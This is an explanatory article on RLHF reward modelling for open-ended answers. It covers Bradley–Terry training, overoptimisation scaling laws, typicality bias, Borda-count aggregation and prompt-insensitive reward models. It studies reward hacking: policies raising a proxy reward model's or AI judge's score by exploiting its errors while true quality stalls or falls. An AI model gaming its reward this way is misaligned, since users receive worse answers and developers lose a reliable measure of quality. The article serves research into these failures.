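# Reward hacking and generic answers in reward-model training for open-ended text

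## How a learned reward trains a model to write open-ended answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three connected processes: collecting the judgements, fitting a reward model that imitates them, and optimising the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities.

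### Requests with no checkable answer

A program can score code by running unit tests, and arithmetic by comparing the final number with the known result. Advice, essays and stories cannot be checked this way, because two good answers may share almost no sentences and there is no reference answer to compare them with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) formally describes text generation as a decision process with known states, actions and transitions but no reward, so developers have to construct a reward from human data.

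Much of what people ask language models for is open-ended. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their contractors classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering.

Suppose a nurse who works night shifts asks a model how to get fit. Answer G recommends 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, more vegetables, seven to nine hours of sleep, and starting small. Answer S is a plan built around the shifts, with two strength sessions on days off, a brisk walk before work, the main meal before the shift starts, and no hard training on the morning a night shift ends. G contains no errors, but it would serve an office worker or a student about as well as it serves the nurse. S would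 make little sense to either of them. G is a generic answer, meaning one that would score about as well for many other prompts or users as for its own.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so developers collect comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

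The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

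If G scores 1.2 and S scores 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the formula predicts that raters will choose G about 60% of the time. Training fits the reward model to the raters' actual choices by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose. In this example, the pair's loss is 0.51 if the rater picks G and 0.91 if the rater picks S. When the rater picks S, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

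The formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the nurse's question wouldn't change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

The comparisons are noisy. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of others with 69.6% accuracy. Even perfect agreement would not show that the contractors understood what users wanted. They had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may interpret a prompt differently from how the user meant it. The person who compares G with S is probably not a nurse and does not have to live by the plan.

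### Training the policy against the score

The policy normally starts as a copy of a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that starting point serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

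The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05. With that weight, if the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce G, the penalty subtracts 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 reward points, each time the policy produces it. This is less than the 0.4 by which G outscores S in the example. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each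 answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In practice the policy approaches that solution by policy gradient. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\Big(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

so that answers with a high score, net of the penalty, become more likely relative to the rest. Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a version of this that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO also trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward that a prompt will bring.

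Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and kept it for a general-purpose model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the mathematics experiments), and each answer's advantage, the number that replaces the raw reward in the update, is

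$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the nurse: two versions of G, scoring 1.2 and 1.0, and two versions of S, scoring 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes both versions of G more likely and both versions of S less likely. Because of the division, the advantages would be the same if the four scores were ten times closer together.

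An AI judge, a language model with written instructions to grade or compare answers, can replace the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that the mathematics is unchanged but the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases enter the reward, where a policy can learn to exploit them. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, used an AI judge to train an advice model. The policy wrote eight replies to each person's situation, and Google's open model Gemma rated every reply from 1 to 7 on tone, understanding of the situation, truthfulness, potential harm and padding. The GRPO reward was the average of the five ratings, with harm and padding reversed. In an earlier experiment, Gemma and a second AI judge had agreed with the majority ranking of human raters on 72–73% of pairs, about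 as often as Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another.

### Reward hacking

A reward model only estimates quality, so a policy trained against it can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors as readily as by writing better answers. Reward hacking means raising the training score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the true objective must get worse while the proxy score improves. A policy that drifts from a specific answer to an equally useful generic one because the generic one scores higher has hacked the reward under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

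The classic demonstration of reward hacking in the narrow sense is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true quality changes during optimisation. Collecting human verdicts at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the proxies, using PPO without a KL penalty in some experiments and best-of-n sampling in others. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

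In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and a later, higher peak. A KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy; it only made the policy stop moving away sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

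Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained only on cases where the longer answer was better will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, selecting on it would still raise the gold score, though less efficiently.

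*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The same formula fits the rate at which GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more information for further optimisation to use. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500 over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by a factor of only 1.4. This curve explained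 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score for their smallest proxy, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than that it follows this exact curve.

These experiments don't measure a problem that bears directly on G and S. The gold model learned from human raters. If those raters favour stock advice, the gold model will too, and its score can keep rising while the policy gives everyone the same advice. Gao and colleagues list this second gap, between the labels and what people want, as the main limitation of their set-up.

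### Three forms of generic-answer collapse

Generic-answer collapse occurs when training moves most of a policy's probability onto generic answers. It can appear in three places, each of which needs a different measurement.

Across prompts, different questions get much the same answer, whether they come from the nurse, a new parent or a retired runner. G. Kumar and colleagues measured something close to this in advice. They sorted replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit into five styles, according to whether the reply comforts or challenges and whether it helps the person make a realistic choice. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro used a single reassuring style in 91.3–99.8% of their replies, compared with 46.2% of human replies. An AI judge did the sorting, and other judges found gaps of different sizes in the same direction. Two replies in one style can still contain different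 advice, so these figures show only that the approach is similar. Reward training also doesn't account for all of the similarity. In the open model Olmo 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, the reassuring style's share rose from 26.9% to 70.2% during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and was 74.0% in the final model.

Different people who send the same prompt get the same answer, although they would want different ones. Suppose the nurse types only "How do I get fit?" and the model has access to earlier conversations that mention the night shifts. A reward that depends only on the prompt and answer cannot score S higher for the nurse and another plan higher for the runner. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) in which training on a single reward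 could amplify a majority's preference until it was almost completely dominant.

In the literature, "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse" usually means that a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 and estimated how many were effectively distinct in meaning. The number fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished versions. For story prompts it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. In one finished version, the stories' vocabulary became more varied as their content converged, so a count of distinct phrases would have missed the collapse. Here too, supervised fine-tuning caused much of the loss. The version trained for direct answers lost 38% of the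 base model's diversity at that stage and another 23% in preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports models whose answers varied more than the human text they were meant to match, so collapse is not inevitable.

A policy can show one of these forms without the others. If it gives the nurse S all sixteen times, it has collapsed across samples, but its answer isn't generic. A policy that picks at random from a dozen differently organised versions of G looks diverse on repeated sampling but still ignores the night shifts. Kirk and colleagues measured two of the forms. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts to measure variety within a prompt, and took one answer from each prompt to measure variety between prompts. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF substantially reduced variety within a prompt. It reduced variety between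 prompts less, and only on some of their metrics.

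## Why preference data and averaging over people favour the safe answer

A reward model can score the generic answer G above S, the plan built around the nurse's shifts, before anyone uses it to train a policy. This may happen because raters like familiar text, so each person's choices favour G. It may also happen when every rater picks exactly what suits them but they want different things, in which case the preference for G appears only when developers pool their choices.

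### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They take the hypothesis from older work in psychology. People come to like what they encounter often, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also scrutinise information less when it fits what they already believe.

To test this on preference data, they needed a number for how typical an answer is. They used its probability under a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no fine-tuning. They then wrote the reward as

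$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when two answers to the same prompt compete. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then $\sigma(\Delta r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\, \Delta \log \pi_{\text{base}})$, where Δ is the difference between the two answers. If they are equally good, the first term vanishes, and α shows up in how often raters pick the likelier one.

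The main estimate uses the dataset from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), built at NVIDIA. About 200 annotators rated some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts which answer got the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports estimates of 0.46 and 0.49, respectively, using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for the difference in correctness.

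Suppose S is exactly as good as G, but the base model's log-probability averages 0.7 higher per token for G, so it assigns G's tokens about twice the probability on average. With α = 0.57, typicality raises G's score above S's by 0.57 × 0.7, or about 0.4. This equals the gap between the scores of 1.2 and 0.8 in the earlier example, and it is enough for raters to choose G 60% of the time.

The reward formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. Over 100 tokens, a difference of 0.7 per token adds up to 70, and an α of 0.57 would put G 40 points ahead, so no rater would ever choose S. For answers of that length, α in the formula should be about 0.006. This correction matters because the ratio of α to β sets how strongly optimisation sharpens the policy towards typical answers.

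Zhang and colleagues also ran a rougher check on four other preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6–61.7% of pairs, with the lowest agreement on a set of human-judged summaries. GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. But this check doesn't control for quality, so the pattern may arise because base models assign higher probabilities to good answers than to bad ones.

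Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised a measure of variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under a direct request. Most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the score rose from 30.0 to 58.8 with a plain request for a list, and to 62.5 when the request also mentioned probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. The gain is also weak evidence about why variety was lost, since asking for a list could restore it whatever the cause.

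### What else α could be measuring

Familiar text may also be clearer. HelpSteer annotators rated coherence, defined as consistency and clarity of expression, and these ratings correlate with helpfulness at 0.63. To measure coherence automatically in their own models, Wang, Dong and colleagues used perplexity under a base model, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Another group used essentially the same quantity to measure typicality. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, so part of α may be a reward for writing well.

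HelpSteer's statistics suggest that coherence ratings explain little of the variance in helpfulness beyond what correctness explains. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of that variance (the square of its correlation with helpfulness, 0.85), and all four other ratings, including correctness, together account for 73.0%. However, these figures pool every prompt, and a five-point scale could easily miss differences in clarity that still influence a rater.

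The answers also all came from a single 43-billion-parameter model, and when a model produces improbable text the cause is often a slip. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to isolate AI judges' preference for unpredictable stories. For one model family they never got a clean comparison, because pushing the stories towards less likely wording damaged too many of them. S is improbable because it is about night shifts, not because a sentence has gone wrong. HelpSteer also leans towards tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting from a supplied text, where the expected wording is often the right one. An α estimated on HelpSteer may not carry over to advice or fiction.

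Even a real preference for typical text need not be a preference for generic text. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

The first term on the right measures how common the answer is regardless of the prompt. The second measures how strongly the answer is tied to this prompt. G scores high on the first because stock fitness advice is everywhere, and S scores high on the second because few questions other than the nurse's would lead to it. Typicality bias weights both terms equally, so it favours G only if G's lead on the first is larger than S's lead on the second.

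Reward models may add their own bias toward common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for single words with how common those words are in English. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten scored common words higher. But common words also tend to be more positive, and only two models still scored them higher after the researchers controlled for sentiment. For a prompt about the "worst" thing, seven models scored common words higher before that control and eight did after it. The researchers suggest that word frequency leaks into the reward model from its base model, which could happen even if raters didn't prefer common words.

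The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges' favouritism towards answers from their own model family shrinks by 61% after accounting for how likely the judge finds each answer. It too warns that familiarity may reflect real quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of 7-billion-parameter models judge which of two short stories was better, with length held fixed. For each unit by which a story's log-probability per token exceeded the other's, the final OLMo-2 judge was about 7 percentage points more likely to choose it, while the final Zephyr judge was about 8 points less likely. An α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points near an even split. With only ten story prompts, the uncertainty range for OLMo-2 includes that figure, but there is no sign that all judges strongly favour predictable text.

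Likely text may also suit more people. If the annotators wanted different things, the likelier answer could have won because fewer of them disliked it, even if no annotator was biased towards the familiar.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns from people who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, because developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. The rater's mood and the instructions they were following can also be hidden context.

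Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the share of all raters who choose $y$ over $y'$, with ties split evenly. The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate over the $n$ answers in the pool, itself included:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y').$$

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts if it has unlimited data, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each answer any score.

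The reason is visible in the training loss. At its minimum, a small change to any one score makes no difference, and for each answer $y$ this condition works out as

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} p(y \succ y').$$

The left side is the total win rate that the fitted scores $\hat r$ predict for $y$, and the right side is $n$ times its Borda count. Since the left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, a higher Borda count requires a higher score. (The published proof adds a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

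### A compromise that is nobody's first choice

Suppose three equally large groups of people (shift workers, new parents and retired runners) send only the prompt "How do I get fit?" Plan A, which is much like S, is for the shift workers, plan B is for the new parents and plan C is for the retired runners. Each group gives its own plan 9 out of 10 and the other two plans 3. Everyone gives G a 6.

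| Answer | Shift workers | New parents | Retired runners | Mean | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.458 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 0.458 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.458 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.625 |

When voters compare G with A, the shift workers vote for A and the other two groups vote for G. G beats B and C by the same two-thirds majority. When voters compare A with B, the retired runners have no preference and split evenly, so the result is a tie. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these votes are higher for G than for each plan by ln 2, or 0.69, since σ(0.69) is two thirds. G gets the highest score even though nobody ranks it first and every voter has judged correctly and honestly.

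Here the reward model and the mean both rank G first, but they can disagree. If everyone gives G a 4 instead of a 6, its mean drops below that of the plans, but no vote changes, because 4 still beats 3. The reward model therefore still puts G 0.69 ahead. The comparisons are the same whether G is worth 6 or 4, so no method of fitting them could recover the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean score from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

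Noise in the votes helps a little. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these ratings as their scores, votes split more evenly when preferences are narrow, so the data contain some information about strength of feeling. G then loses at a rating of 4 but wins at any rating above about 4.1, so there is still a range in which the fitted reward ranks G higher and the mean rating does not.

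The specific answer can also lose when most users prefer it. If G is again worth 6, votes follow the ratings exactly, and shift workers make up 55% of users, with the rest divided equally between the other groups, then A's mean is 6.3 and it beats every rival in a straight vote, including G. But A's Borda count is 0.594, while G's is still 0.625. The reward model ranks G first because G beats B and C by wider margins than A does. A overtakes G only when shift workers exceed 60% of users.

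*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this tendency as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. With a large enough majority, the same rule produces a different failure. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information lower, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

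### How much the Borda count matters in practice

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently, the Borda count and the mean give the same order. Ordinary carelessness among raters is therefore fairly harmless in large datasets. Disagreement can distort the ranking when opinions are much more divided about some answers than about others, as with A and G.

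In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the higher mean score, but medium ones have the higher Borda count, winning only 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on conversations labelled by three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. Without information about which type had labelled each conversation, the model ordered 89.6% of the test pairs as the true average would. Using labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. The experiment shows that Borda and the mean can often coincide, but the users disagreed only about length, so the figure is no guide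 to advice or stories.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. Shirali and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They estimated how much each political group liked each option, then varied how often each option came up for comparison. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. A developer who collects comparisons mostly among stock answers may therefore get a different reward from one who includes more specific answers, even with the same raters and unlimited data.

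Real preference datasets contain hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used one from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. They suggest that a cautious developer could train on the low end of each answer's range. Using the low end made their reward models less likely to prefer harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety rules. For open-ended advice, this caution would make matters worse by favouring G, which has a low end of 6, over A, which has a low end of 3 because two groups dislike it.

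### When the average is the right target

However, if the system can't know who is asking, it has to choose one answer for everybody or pick at random. In the example with equal groups, G scores 6 on average, while A scores 5, as does a random choice among A, B and C. A reward that favours G is then working as intended, and it would be odd to call the result reward hacking. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat high average satisfaction as a minimal requirement for any training method that serves people with different tastes.

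Shirali and colleagues give a more technical reason to favour the average. Comparisons fix each group's scores only up to an added constant. Under some ways of combining groups, such as maximising the score of the least satisfied one, adding a constant to one group's scores can change which answer wins, even though no comparison has changed. This can't happen with a weighted average, and equal weights per person are the natural choice. They add that choosing the weights is still a social decision, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.

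This defence applies to maximising the mean, but standard training follows the Borda count. It justifies G when G is worth 6, but not when it is worth 4. Gölz and colleagues calculate how far average satisfaction can fall below the best possible. Suppose people choose consistently enough to pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, any training method will achieve only about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction in some population. The guarantee for standard RLHF is weaker still, and limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model can make its worst case much worse. These populations are constructed, so the results bound the possible loss but give little evidence of its usual size.

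The defence also depends on the system having to answer at once. A model could ask what the person's week looks like before it recommends anything. Even if the question lowers the user's satisfaction by one point, each group ends up with 8 instead of 6. A reward model trained on comparisons of single replies may never account for that benefit, because the rater scores the question and not the plan that would have followed.

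Most importantly, the average has to be over the people who might have sent this prompt, given everything the system can see. If the prompt is only "How do I get fit?", those people could include all three groups. But the nurse in the original example said that she works nights. Among people who say this, A averages close to 9 and G still averages 6, so G is no longer the best compromise. Rewards that depend on the user apply the same reasoning to facts the prompt leaves out. However, a fact in the prompt can help only if it changes the reward model's score.

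## Reward models that score the answer and hardly look at the prompt

A reward model receives both the prompt and the answer, but Bradley–Terry training does little to make it use the prompt. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each training example usually contains a different pair of answers, because there are far more possible answers than examples in any dataset. A reward model can therefore reduce the loss by learning which answers tend to be chosen, regardless of the prompt.

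Repeated answers would make this harder. Suppose the data contained G and S twice, once under the nurse's question, where the rater chose S, and once under an office worker's, where the rater chose G. A reward model that ignored the prompt would give G the same lead $g$ both times, so its average loss on the two examples would be

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(-g) + \log \sigma(g)\big].$$

This loss is lowest at $g = 0$, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69, the same as guessing. A reward model can do better only by using the prompt. In ordinary data, raters compare fitness answers to a fitness question and tax answers to a tax question, and a model that scores tidy lists and a reassuring tone highly could predict many of their choices on both without using the prompt.

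To see what this does to the policy, write the score as $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$, where $r_2$ is the prompt-free reward. The exact solution of the training objective then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{r_2(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every prompt, so an answer with a high prompt-free reward gains probability on any prompt where the reference model might produce it. The reference model almost never answers a tax question with G, which limits G to fitness questions. Smaller features, such as a stock opening or the advice to start small, fit almost anywhere and earn the same reward each time.

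### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters to QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model that does well on standard benchmarks. They measured the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in pairs from two of its training datasets. Then they replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and measured the gap again. The new gaps stayed centred on the original values, so the model would usually favour the same answer whatever the question.

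The model may still give off-topic answers lower scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) observe in *Poolwise* that a test based on the gap between two scores cancels any change that affects both equally. Suppose that swapping the nurse's question for one about tax returns lowers G's score from 1.2 to −2.0 and S's from 0.8 to −2.4. Both scores drop by 3.2, so the gap is still 0.4. Individual scores do depend on the prompt. When they gave reward models the same fixed instruction in place of every prompt, the correlation between the average score of a prompt's answers and their average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

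S and G are both about fitness, so being able to spot off-topic answers doesn't help a reward model choose between them. A more relevant test changes the prompt from one that suits G to one that suits S and checks whether the ranking changes too. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers in contrasting styles, and then a prompt for each answer that made it the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

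Because every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the others, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on best of four. A reward model that gets 70% of pairs right could still prefer the same answer under both tailored prompts in up to 60% of pairs. These prompts also make the desired style fairly plain, whereas the nurse only mentions a fact about her life, and the reward model has to work out what that fact means for an exercise plan.

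### Splitting the score gap

To measure the prompt-free part, Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two answers. For a given pair, $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ under prompt $x$. Then

$$\Delta r(x) = \Delta r_1(x) + \Delta r_2.$$

The prompt-free gap, $\Delta r_2$, is the lead that the reward model gives $y_1$ when the prompt is unknown. The prompt-related gap, $\Delta r_1$, is Mao and colleagues' term for what the prompt adds once it is specified. Many splits would satisfy the equation. To choose one, they treat each gap as the source of a random preference label, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Labels drawn from the prompt-related gap must carry no information about which answer wins when the prompt is unknown, and must be as unpredictable as possible across the dataset. They prove that a split meets these requirements if, for every pair of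 answers,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average covers the prompts that the two answers might have been written for. Once the prompt-free gap is removed, neither answer has an advantage until the prompt is known.

Suppose three prompts are equally likely, and G leads S by 0.4 for the nurse, 1.5 for a student and 2.6 for an office worker. A prompt-free gap of 1.5 satisfies the condition, since subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of −1.1, 0 and 1.1, whose win probabilities average one half. The nurse's night shifts move the score gap 1.1 points towards S, but G's prompt-free lead of 1.5 is larger, so G still wins by 0.4.

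A binary search finds the prompt-free gap without training another model. The average in the condition falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so the average at each trial value shows whether to go higher or lower. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the gap must lie between −10 and 10, and the search starts at 0. The three win probabilities average 0.78 at 0, so the answer must be above 0. The next two trial values, 5 and 2.5, give averages of 0.04 and 0.30, which are both too low. At 1.25 the average is 0.55, so the answer lies between 1.25 and 2.5. Further halving converges to 1.5.

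The result depends heavily on how the prompts are weighted. If developers have the model that wrote the answers, they can calculate exact weights from how likely it was to write both answers for each prompt. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. In the example, giving the nurse's prompt a weight of 0.8 would reduce the prompt-free gap from 1.5 to about 0.7. With all the weight on her prompt, it would be 0.4, and the method would count the whole gap as prompt-free. Few other questions would lead to an answer like S, so exact weights would put nearly everything on the nurse's prompt, and the method could no longer distinguish the effect of her shifts from a general preference for G.

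### Why not take a plain average?

Mao and colleagues reject a simpler estimate of an answer's prompt-free reward, its average score over prompts, because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. In their example, one answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 everywhere else. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. Under their condition, the second answer is ahead by about 1 point, because a gap of a million counts for no more than one certain win.

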